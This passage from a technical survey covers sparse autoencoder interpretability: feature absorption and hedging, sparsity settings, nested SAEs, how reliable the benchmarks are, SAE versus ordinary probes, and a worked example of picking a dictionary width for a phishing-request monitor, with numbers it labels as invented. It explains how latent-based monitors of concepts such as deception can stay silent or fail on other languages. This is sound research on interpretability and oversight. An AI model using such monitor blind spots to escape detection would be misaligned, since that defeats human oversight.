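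## Can a catalogued feature stay silent when its concept appears?

If a dictionary contains a latent for deception, an auditor could check what it responds to, then monitor it while people use the model. This works only if the latent is active whenever the model represents deception, but there is good evidence that latents often fail to activate on some examples of their concept. The best-understood cause is absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive on inputs where a more specific latent activates instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and showed why training produces it.

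These gaps are easy to overlook because researchers interpret a latent by reading examples on which it activated, and those examples never include text where it failed to activate when it should have.

### Why training rewards silence

Take a general feature, "deception", and a specific one, "phishing email", which the model represents only when it also represents deception. Call their directions $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{s}$, and suppose that they have length 1 and are perpendicular. A number δ between 0 and 1 describes how much of the general direction has moved into the specific latent:

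| | Encoder vector | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | $\mathbf{g} - \delta\mathbf{s}$ | $\mathbf{g}$ |
| Specific latent | $\mathbf{s}$ | $\mathbf{s} + \delta\mathbf{g}$ |

A latent's strength is the inner product of its encoder vector with the activation, or zero if that is negative. When the text contains some other kind of deception, the activation is $\mathbf{g}$. The general latent then has strength 1, the specific latent has strength 0, and the reconstruction is exact. When the text is a phishing email, the activation is $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$, the general latent has strength 1 − δ, and the specific latent has strength 1. The reconstruction is

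$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{g} + (\mathbf{s} + \delta\mathbf{g}) = \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}$$

which is also exact, whatever the value of δ. The reconstruction error therefore does nothing to discourage absorption.

The sparsity penalty encourages it. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the general one is. The expected sum of the two strengths is

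$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

which falls steadily as δ rises. If $p_{11}$ is 0.1 and $p_{10}$ is 0.3, the sum falls from 0.5 with no absorption to 0.4 with full absorption. The general latent is then silent on every phishing email, which makes up a quarter of all the deception in the text.

This version lets the specific latent's decoder direction grow longer than 1. If training holds its length at 1, the latent needs a higher strength and the sum falls only to about 0.44, but it still falls at every step, so the incentive remains.

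Absorption doesn't require such a strict hierarchy. When Chanin and colleagues let the specific feature occur without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent's strength dropped from 1 to 0.67 when both features were present. When they instead varied the general feature's strength, its latent was weakly active on some inputs with both features and inactive on others. An auditor who set an alarm threshold could miss the weak activations too. A TopK-style SAE, which has no penalty on strengths, also showed absorption.

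### The word "short"

To measure absorption in a real model, researchers need a concept they can identify every time it occurs. Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for a word's first letter and trained a probe to read the letter from the activations at that word. They then searched Gemma Scope dictionaries for the latents that best matched each letter.

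In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents at layer 3, one latent seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean it was active on every word that starts with S and on no others. It was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe could detect its first letter. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead.

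The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent activated about five times as strongly on this word as the main latent did on other S words, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

Two further tests showed that the model was using this contribution. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other latent did. Once the researchers had deleted the S component from the latent's direction, removing the latent had no significant effect. The information about the first letter was therefore still present, but in a latent that an auditor would label "the word *short*".

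The absorption rate measures how often this happens. It counts words that meet three conditions:

- The probe identifies the first letter correctly, but every latent for that letter is silent.
- One other latent matters much more than the rest to the model's answer.
- That latent's direction has a component along the probe's direction.

The rate is this count divided by the number of words the probe gets right. It was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. Absorption appeared in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. A wider dictionary has room for additional, more specific latents, each of which can activate in place of a general one on some inputs. The wide dictionaries that an auditor needs for rare concepts are therefore likely to have less reliable latents for general concepts.

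The rate is probably an underestimate for first letters, because it leaves out cases where the main latent is only weakened and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so removing latents at the original word has little effect.

It is less clear how far the result extends to concepts like deception. Spelling may be unusually prone to absorption, because a word always has the same first letter and many words have their own latents. Deception takes many forms, and a dictionary might have specific latents for only a few of them. The mathematical argument applies to any general concept with specific cases, but nobody can infer the absorption rate for deception from the rate for the letter S.

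An auditor could look for gaps by adding up the contributions of all active latents and measuring how much of the general direction the full reconstruction contains. For "short", this would reveal the S direction. But the auditor would already need to know the general direction, usually from a probe for a concept named in advance.

Searching the dictionary alone may also reveal suspicious pairs. In the phishing email example, absorption makes the two decoder directions overlap, yet the general latent's encoder gives zero when applied to the specific latent's decoder direction. Chanin and colleagues suggest searching for such mismatches between encoder and decoder, but caution that absorption may not be the only cause.

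### A matching direction is not enough

Researchers often decide whether a dictionary has found a feature by comparing directions. This can mislead even when the features form no hierarchy, as Bal (2026) showed in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. Bal trained two TopK SAEs, each with 128 latents, on the activations of a small network that represented 22 features in eight dimensions. Bal paired each feature with the latent whose decoder direction was closest and counted a similarity of at least 0.90 as a match. Bal then presented each feature alone 500 times and recorded whether the paired latent was ever active.

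The better SAE had matches for all 22 features, but two of the matched latents were never active for their feature. Both had similarities above 0.999, so they were not borderline matches. A deliberately poor SAE had 18 matches, and three of those latents were also never active for their feature.

In all five cases, the network had stored two features in opposite directions. Bal's comparison ignored the sign, so one latent matched both features. Because a latent's strength can't be negative, that latent was active for only one of them. An auditor who checked the sign would notice that the latent pointed the wrong way for the other feature. Bal also tested only the closest latent for each feature, so some other latent may have responded correctly. The experiment is therefore better evidence against careless matching than against the dictionaries.

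The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, up to 77%, for the poor SAE. That figure comes from an earlier run and counts the nearest latent for every feature, although most were not close enough to pass the 0.90 threshold. Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts, with a threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, too few to estimate a rate, and one of the matches was silent.

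*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) argues more generally that latents can be compared by direction, by when they are active, by their effect on the model's output or by their descriptions, and that these comparisons can disagree. Which comparison matters depends on the purpose. Direction matters for steering. In Bal's network, pushing backwards along a silent latent's direction raised the missing feature. For monitoring, an auditor needs evidence about when the latent is active.

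### Narrower dictionaries mix features together

If absorption gets worse with width, a narrower dictionary might reduce it, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that narrowing causes the opposite problem, which they call hedging. When a dictionary lacks room for a feature, training mixes part of that feature into the latents for features that tend to occur with it.

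The phishing example shows why, if we assume that the dictionary has room for only one latent and ignore the sparsity penalty. If the latent points exactly along "deception", it rebuilds the general feature perfectly but misses the specific one, so the average squared error is 0.1. If it tilts about 17 degrees towards "phishing email", it is slightly wrong on every kind of deception, but the average error falls to 0.07, the lowest possible for one latent whose encoder and decoder share a direction. At that angle, its phishing component is about 30% as large as its deception component.

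A correlation between the features is enough to cause hedging. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one picks up a *negative* component of the other. When the researchers made the two features independent, the latent learned one of them correctly.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| When it occurs | Both features have latents, and one feature nearly always implies the other | Only one of two correlated features has a latent |
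| Gets worse as the dictionary becomes | Wider | Narrower |
| Problem for an auditor | The latent misses some examples of its concept | The latent is partly about something else |

In language models, *Feature Hedging* measures hedging indirectly, by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the components that the new latents now cover. The measure is how far the old decoder directions move within the space spanned by the new ones, minus the movement expected for random directions.

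In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse at widths of 4,096 and below, but it was still present in the widest dictionaries tested, which had 65,536 latents. In one case, the researchers added a single latent, which came to respond to style sheet links in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use. Before the addition, the "rel" latent had apparently included part of the style sheet feature.

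No width in this range avoids both problems. A narrow dictionary has fewer specific latents to cause absorption, but more of its latents are mixtures.

### The number of active latents matters too

An SAE with enough latents for every feature can still learn mixtures of features if too few latents can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this in *Sparse but Wrong*, using artificial data with 50 correlated features, of which 11 were present at a time on average. SAEs with an L0 (average number of active latents) of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features.

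The reconstruction error does not show when L0 is too low. At an L0 of 5, the SAE with mixed latents had an error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. The researchers also prove that, when L0 is too low, training that starts from the correct dictionary moves away from it. Comparing SAEs by their error at the same L0, a standard practice, could therefore lead researchers to reject a correct dictionary.

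In the artificial data, the decoder directions of correct dictionaries also overlapped less. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measured the average overlap in SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100, and the researchers conclude that most SAEs in common use are too sparse.

This conclusion is plausible but uncertain, because nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. On one Gemma layer, the overlap was almost equally low over a wide range of L0, so measuring overlap is better for ruling out very low values than for picking the best one. The first-letter experiment found the cleanest single latents at an L0 of roughly 25 to 100, depending on the layer, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0 values. A single L0 may be too low for some latents and too high for others,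 as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect.

### Training several widths at once

Instead of choosing one width, researchers can train a dictionary that has to work at several. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a set of nested dictionaries, named after Russian dolls. The first few latents form a small dictionary, which sits inside a larger one, and so on. Each must reconstruct the activations without help from the latents outside it. The loss adds up their errors:

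$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of sizes, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and the last term revives dead latents. One set used in practice is 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768.

Suppose the small dictionary contains the latent for deception, and only the large one contains the latent for phishing emails. If the deception latent stays active on phishing emails, the small dictionary's average error is 0.1, because it misses only the phishing feature. If the deception latent goes silent on them, the small dictionary misses both features and its error doubles to 0.2. Full absorption would still reduce the sum of strengths by 0.1, but with a small sparsity penalty this no longer makes up for the extra error.

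Bussmann and colleagues first tested nested SAEs on artificial data with a known hierarchy. When specific features were present, an ordinary SAE's general latent did not activate, while the nested SAE's general latent did. Ordinary SAEs trained on a small model of children's stories had the same problem. One with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent.

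On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active latents per token, nested SAEs had markedly lower absorption rates than ordinary ones. They also showed less composition, which the researchers measured by how similar each decoder direction was to its nearest neighbour. Latents that combine concepts, such as "blue square" and "blue circle", have similar directions because both contain "blue". However, the nested SAEs' reconstructions were slightly less accurate, and training took somewhat longer.

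*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) supports these findings with a separate comparison on GPT-2 Small. Among dictionaries of about 24,000 latents trained at four sparsity levels, nested SAEs did better than TopK SAEs on absorption, splitting and composition.

The improvement brings a risk of hedging, because the inner dictionaries are narrow. In the phishing example, the loss favors tilting an inner dictionary's only latent by 17 degrees, as it does in any other dictionary of that size. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss, so that absorption and hedging partly cancel. In a small artificial example, the right weight gave a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, making each dictionary's weight 0.75 times that of the next larger one improved several test scores over both ordinary and standard nested SAEs, while absorption stayed low. But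 the paper also shows that one weight can't always balance the two errors for every feature.

Cao and colleagues build the hierarchy into the SAE. Each specific latent has a parent and can be active only when that parent is. Their SAE roughly matched nested SAEs on absorption and reconstructed activations more accurately, but had many more dead latents. The design also creates a new risk for monitoring, because if a parent latent wrongly stays silent, every latent below it is silent too.

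Another extension is to look for a small group of reliable latents. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a nested SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 latents. They kept the latents in its smallest dictionary that contributed most to the model's predictions, then trained a new SAE around those latents' encoder vectors. They ran seven rounds of this, and 197 latents were selected in both of the last two. Using these 197 as a fixed core improved several test scores.

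These 197 latents are a poor basis for a list of dangers. Each round inherited its core from the previous one, so a latent's survival doesn't show that independent training runs would also find it. The selection also favours common features. It scores each latent by a high percentile of its contribution across tokens. At the 99th percentile (the paper's example), a latent active on fewer than 1% of tokens scores zero.

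### Is the hierarchy the model's own?

Nested and tree-shaped SAEs arrange latents in levels even if the model's own concepts aren't organized that way. The researcher also chooses the number and size of the levels, just as they choose the width of an ordinary dictionary. If the model has no general concept corresponding to an upper-level latent, an auditor could mistake the SAE's grouping for part of the model's reasoning.

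A common test for a hierarchy is whether the general latent is active whenever the specific one is. Cao and colleagues show that this test is too weak. In one of their dictionaries, a latent for time expressions such as "today" and "morning" passed the test as the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was slightly active on those words. Another latent, which had no clear meaning, was active on about 20% of tokens, so it appeared to be the parent of many unrelated latents.

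They also require the general latent's direction to help rebuild the specific concept. To find that concept's direction, they train a probe to predict when the specific latent is active. More of the pairs passed both tests in their tree-shaped SAEs than in the other designs, although some still failed. But the probe is trained on the SAE's own latent, so passing shows only that the dictionary is consistent with itself, and the model may not use the hierarchy.

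Researchers could get better evidence by changing the general part of a specific representation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. The experiment with "short" did this for one concept and showed that the model used the general direction even though the general latent did not activate. For "Lily", researchers could remove the part shared with other female names and check whether the model still produces "she".

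## Which width works best for probing and steering?

Many uses of a dictionary don't require a complete list of features. A researcher who wants to detect one concept, or to make a model express it less, can use any dictionary that handles that concept well. Leask and colleagues therefore advise researchers to try SAEs of several widths on each task and use the one that suits that task.

They ran two small tests on the eight GPT-2 dictionaries. In the first, they trained classifiers on the activity of a single latent, using eight datasets with tasks such as judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews or identifying the language of a text. Accuracy showed no consistent trend with width, and the pattern varied by dataset. In the second, they removed up to 50 latents associated with one concept and checked whether this damaged a classifier for that concept without damaging classifiers for other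 concepts. On the two datasets they used, wider dictionaries generally did worse, though not every increase in width made the results worse.

Sparsity is unlikely to explain either result, because the eight dictionaries have similar L0 values. But these tests cover only one layer of one small model from 2019.

### What improves and what gets worse

The broadest comparison of widths comes from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), whose *SAEBench* is a set of eight tests for SAEs. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on one middle layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

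Two of the eight tests measure how cleanly a dictionary isolates a concept. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) works like the earlier experiment with a classifier that told professors from nurses by gender. The researchers remove the few latents most associated with gender and calculate

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

where $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the classifier's accuracies before and after the removal, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on unbiased data. If removing the latents raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, and an unbiased classifier reaches 90%, the score is 0.5.

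*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) uses several classifiers, such as one per profession. If removing the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 12 percentage points and the others' by an average of 2, the score is 0.10. Leask and colleagues used an early version of this test in their second experiment.

The table summarises the results for seven of the tests on the Gemma models.

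| Test | What a good score means | As width grows | L0 that tends to do best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model still predicts text well from the reconstruction | Better | High |
| Automated interpretability | A language model can describe a latent and predict its activity | Better | Low |
| Sparse probing | One latent is enough to detect a named concept | Little difference | Moderate |
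| Absorption | General latents stay active on specific cases | Worse, but only slightly for nested (Matryoshka) SAEs | High |
| SCR | A few latents hold all of an unwanted concept | Worse for most designs, better for nested SAEs | Moderate |
| TPP | Different concepts have different latents | Worse for most designs | High |
| Unlearning | Suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology and little else | Depends on the layer | No clear pattern |

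The eighth test, RAVEL, measures whether researchers can edit one fact without disturbing related ones, and it bears mainly on steering.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison on public Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. No width was best on every test, because reconstruction and interpretability scores kept rising with width while absorption, SCR and TPP scores kept getting worse.

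They suspect that feature splitting explains the decline. If a wide dictionary represents gender with thirty latents instead of five, removing twenty latents leaves more of the concept behind. They also considered a simpler explanation, that twenty latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. When they varied the number removed, most designs still did worse with the wider dictionary. The exceptions were the nested SAEs, which had the highest SCR scores, and the original ReLU design, which had the lowest.

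In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) gives detailed SCR scores for two Gemma Scope dictionaries from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Each score is an average over five runs of the test.

| Latents removed | SCR at width 16,384 | SCR at width 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 |

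Removing ten latents from the narrower dictionary worked slightly better than removing twenty from the wider one, a result that feature splitting would produce. With 100 or more latents removed, the wider dictionary scored higher, but by margins close to the noise in the test. The two dictionaries may also differ in L0, so width may not explain the whole gap.

Training time is another possible confounder. Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAE on the same amount of text, so each latent in the wider ones had fewer examples to learn from. At an L0 of 80, the average latent in a dictionary of 4,096 is active on nearly 10 million of the 500 million tokens, compared with about 600,000 in a dictionary of 65,536. Some of the apparent harm from width may therefore come from too little training. Most scores for the 16,000-latent SAEs had nearly stopped improving after 50 million tokens, but this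 may not hold for wider ones.

An effect of sparsity can also be mistaken for an effect of width. A researcher who compares a wide SAE with an L0 of 40 and a narrow one with an L0 of 160 can't tell which difference produced the result. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise between the tests, although scores on TPP and RAVEL were best at values above 400. They suspect this is because SAEs mix concepts when L0 is low. They recommend testing any new method at several L0 values between 20 and 200.

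### How reliable are the tests?

Chanin's paper is an audit of six of the SAEBench tests, and two of them, SCR and TPP, did badly.

Chanin first scored the same SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the test. Scores for sparse probing, interpretability and one part of RAVEL barely changed, but TPP was very noisy when few latents were removed. With 50 removed, the SAE's TPP score averaged 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably show which was better.

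Chanin then scored SAEs at many points during training. A useful score should generally rise as an SAE learns, but both SCR and TPP fell when 500 latents were removed. With the usual setting of ten latents removed, SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs.

The third check used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and compared their test scores with how well their decoder directions matched the true features. Chanin also constructed a perfect SAE with the true directions and strengths of the 4,096 most common features. With ten latents removed, the perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 removed, SCR scores had a correlation of −0.64 with the SAEs' true quality, so better dictionaries tended to score lower. TPP scores with ten removed had almost no correlation with true quality.

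Sparse probing did much better, with correlations between about 0.5 and 0.9. The most reliable test was a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. However, a dictionary can score near the maximum on probing without being correct. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE could detect a single known feature with over 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

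Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. This weakens the evidence that wide dictionaries are worse for removing concepts, because both Leask and colleagues and SAEBench rely on these tests. Wide dictionaries may still be worse, since the audit didn't test whether the scores are unreliable for comparing widths, and all the SAEs trained on artificial data had the same width. Absorption also gets worse with width, which is separate evidence that wide dictionaries spread concepts over more latents. The audit did not cover the absorption test.

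Small differences between SAEs are hard to detect even with the better tests. Chanin trained four variants of a nested SAE, each with three seeds, and calculated 34 scores. Only seven scores could distinguish differences between the variants from random variation, and four of those measured reconstruction. On many of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed. A researcher who trains one SAE at each width and picks the highest score may therefore be choosing a width that scored best by chance.

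Another experiment shows why an SAE should be tested for its intended use. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so each latent was active on the same text as before but added the wrong vector to the reconstruction. Such an SAE is useless for steering, but its probing and interpretability scores changed by no more than the noise, because those tests depend only on when latents are active. Its SCR score fell from 0.208 to about zero, and its RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. SCR can therefore detect a badly broken dictionary, even though it ranks working ones poorly.

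### Can random directions score as well?

An SAE could also score well because it has many latents to choose from, rather than because it learned the right ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training SAEs in which some parts could not learn, or could learn only a little. The table shows results for one design, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

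| What training could change | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Everything, but decoder directions had to stay close to a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Everything except the decoder directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Everything except the encoder's directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

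The SAE whose directions were kept near their random starting values edited facts as well as the fully trained one, and its latents were nearly as easy to describe (0.88 against 0.90). For probing with a single latent, fixing the decoder directions completely lowered the score by only 0.03.

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the constrained SAEs match fully trained ones is too strong. Across the models and layers they tested, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. For probing with five latents, the gap in the table is as large as 0.13.

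The directions that had to stay "close" to a random start could also learn a good deal. They needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. A latent that starts perpendicular to a feature's direction can therefore turn until its similarity to the feature is 0.6, which is far above chance but too low to count as a match by the usual standards. When the researchers raised the minimum to 0.95, which caps this similarity at about 0.31, the RAVEL score fell only to 0.68. Learned decoder directions therefore matter less to that score than one would hope, but the experiment doesn't show that they are irrelevant.

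RAVEL can also fail to separate good SAEs from bad ones when the edits have no effect. It averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of the same model, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

These controls are especially important when comparing widths. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance, and a wider dictionary makes this more likely. If a score rises with width, researchers need to check that it rises more than the scores of randomised SAEs of the same widths.

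### Probes without a dictionary

The obvious alternative to using an SAE to detect a concept is to train an ordinary probe directly on the model's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared the two methods on 113 datasets, with tasks that included recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and text written by an AI.

For each dataset, they chose the latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a classifier on those latents. They used up to 512 latents in early trials, then settled on 16 or 128. The competing methods, such as logistic regression, used the full activation vector.

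Width made almost no difference to probing. In Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, which ranged from about 16,000 to a million latents, narrower dictionaries did very slightly better on average. Raising L0 or using more latents in the probe helped more. Chanin's figures for Gemma 2 2B are similar. On the 113-dataset test, single latents from dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 had the same average accuracy, 76.3%.

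One likely reason is that most of these tasks concern common subjects, such as sports, US states and product reviews, which even a narrow dictionary covers. A classifier that uses many latents can also combine the pieces of a concept that a wide dictionary has split. Width could still matter for rare concepts, which a narrow dictionary may not represent at all.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary probes would help a researcher who, for each dataset, picks the method that does best on validation data and applies it to new test data. With SAE probes among the options, the researcher would have picked one for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would have fallen slightly.

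Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes had no average advantage with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, very unequal classes or deliberately wrong labels. One might expect SAEs to help more when data are scarce, because their latents already correspond to recognisable concepts. The main findings also held for Llama 3.1 8B.

The SAE probes also tended to do worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent, from a dictionary of about 131,000, seemed to stand for living rooms. It separated English sentences with and without the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64. The latent was inactive on the French phrase, which an auditor relying on its description would not have known.

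Google DeepMind found a similar weakness on a task closer to safety. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes did better than SAE probes. Training SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap, so the choice of training text mattered here too. The team then made basic SAE research a lower priority.

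SAEs did help Kantamneni and colleagues notice problems in their data. One latent, from a dictionary of a million latents, appeared to respond to ungrammatical sentences. It often conflicted with the labels in a well-known dataset, many of which turned out to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was more accurate than a probe trained on the dataset. But the researchers later found that they could also detect the errors with an ordinary probe, by checking where its most confident predictions contradicted the labels.

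The evidence thus favours an ordinary probe, whatever the width of the SAE, for a concept that researchers can already name and illustrate with examples. The argument for a dictionary is stronger when they don't yet know what to look for, but these comparisons provide little evidence about that situation because every dataset came with labels.

### Steering

Steering with an SAE usually means adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations, or holding the latent at a chosen strength, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment. Two simpler methods need no dictionary. A researcher can ask for the behaviour in the prompt, or can add the *difference in means* to the activations, which is the average activation on examples of the concept minus the average on other examples.

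Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these methods in *AxBench*. A language model judged whether the steered answers expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score, from 0 to 2, is high only if the answers do well on all three criteria.

| Method | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| SAE latents | 0.165 |

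Prompting worked far better than both methods that change activations, but it can't show whether a particular direction inside the model affects its behaviour. The difference in means can test a direction just as a latent can, and it needs only a set of labelled examples.

Part of the SAE's deficit comes from choosing the wrong latents. Researchers usually pick a latent by the text that activates it, but a latent can respond reliably to a concept without making the model talk about it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) instead scored latents by their effect on the model's output. Discarding latents that had little of the intended effect improved steering scores two- to threefold and made SAEs competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. A comparison of widths that picks latents only by their activating text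 could therefore be measuring how well the selection method works at each width.

There is little direct evidence on how width affects steering. The closest comes from RAVEL, which tests edits to what a model says about a particular thing. In one example, researchers take the latents active on "Tokyo" and learn which of their values to copy to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. In Chanin's runs, the Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 latents scored 0.696 and the one with 65,536 scored 0.706. Karvonen and colleagues got 0.87 with a method that learns its own directions from labelled examples, so the choice between an SAE and a supervised method mattered much more than the choice between these two widths.

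The choice of layer can also matter more than width. In the SAEBench unlearning test, researchers push latents associated with dangerous biology to negative values whenever they activate. They then check whether the model fails questions on that subject while still answering questions on history, geography and computer science. At the latest layer tested in each Gemma model, scores were close to zero at every width from about 16,000 to a million, while earlier layers scored higher.

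Splitting gives some reason to expect different widths to suit different goals. Someone who wants the model to mention weekdays in general would probably do better with the single weekday latent in the narrowest GPT-2 dictionary, while someone who wants it to mention only Tuesdays would need a wider dictionary. No published comparison has established which width is best for a given level of detail, so researchers have to find it by testing.

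### Choosing a width for one task

Suppose a company wants to flag messages in which users ask for help writing phishing emails. The staff who review the flagged messages want the monitor to use a single latent, so that they can look up the kinds of text that activate it. The company could choose a width as follows.

1. **Fix the task and the measure.** The team decides to compare monitors by the share of phishing requests they catch when they wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages. It collects labelled messages and divides them into training, validation and test sets. It also sets aside messages in other languages, because a latent that works in English may fail elsewhere.
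2. **Train several widths and seeds at the same L0.** The team trains SAEs with 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 latents on the same layer and the same text, which includes plenty of user requests. It uses a TopK design, which makes it easy to set L0 to 80 for all of them. With three seeds per width, it trains nine SAEs.
3. **Select the latent without using the test set.** For each SAE, the team picks the latent that does best on the validation messages. It applies the same rule at every width.
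4. **Add two comparisons.** One is an ordinary probe trained on the same messages. The other is an SAE of each width with a random encoder that training can't change, to show how well a latent can do by chance. A random decoder would be the wrong control, because detection depends on when a latent is active. For steering, the team would randomise the decoder instead, and compare the SAE with prompting and the difference in means.
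5. **Compare the differences with the noise.** The team measures the spread between seeds before it declares a winner.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Monitor | Phishing requests caught | Standard deviation across seeds | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent, width 16,384 | 71% | 3 points | 38% |
| One latent, width 65,536 | 80% | 3 points | 41% |
| One latent, width 262,144 | 82% | 3 points | 43% |
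| Ordinary probe | 93% | | |

With three seeds per width and a standard deviation $s$ of 3 points, a standard test for comparing two averages requires a difference of about

$$2.78 \times s \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}} \approx 6.8 \text{ points}$$

The middle width scores 9 points higher than the narrowest, compared with a 3-point rise in the random control, so the improvement is probably real. The widest SAE scores only 2 points higher than the middle one, which could be luck. The team would choose the middle width because it takes less compute to train and run than the widest.

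It should then repeat the comparison at L0 values such as 40 and 160. The best L0 may differ between widths, so using a single value could favour one of them. The messages in other languages need a separate check, as the ranking may change.

The probe catches 13 points more than the chosen latent, which is a large difference for a safety monitor. Unless the company has a strong reason to rely on a single latent, it should use the probe to flag messages and the SAE to help staff understand them.

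The team should publish its result with the width, L0, layer, training text and number of seeds, along with the scores for the other widths and the probe. Reporting only that "one latent detects 80% of phishing requests" would be incomplete, because the same model and method gave 71% at another width. If no latent at any of the three widths had worked, the team could conclude only that these SAEs lacked a good latent for the task, since the probe shows that the information is in the model's activations.

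## Which width works best for circuit analysis?

Probing and steering use one latent or a few at a time. The goal of circuit analysis is to explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, which requires many latents and the connections between them. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a model may first identify Texas and then Austin. A circuit for this would have nodes for "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin", with an arrow from each node to the ones it influences.

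A wider dictionary reconstructs more of the model's activity, so it leaves less of the circuit unexplained. But it may also have ten latents for Texas instead of one, which gives the circuit more nodes with weaker connections.

### Latents as nodes

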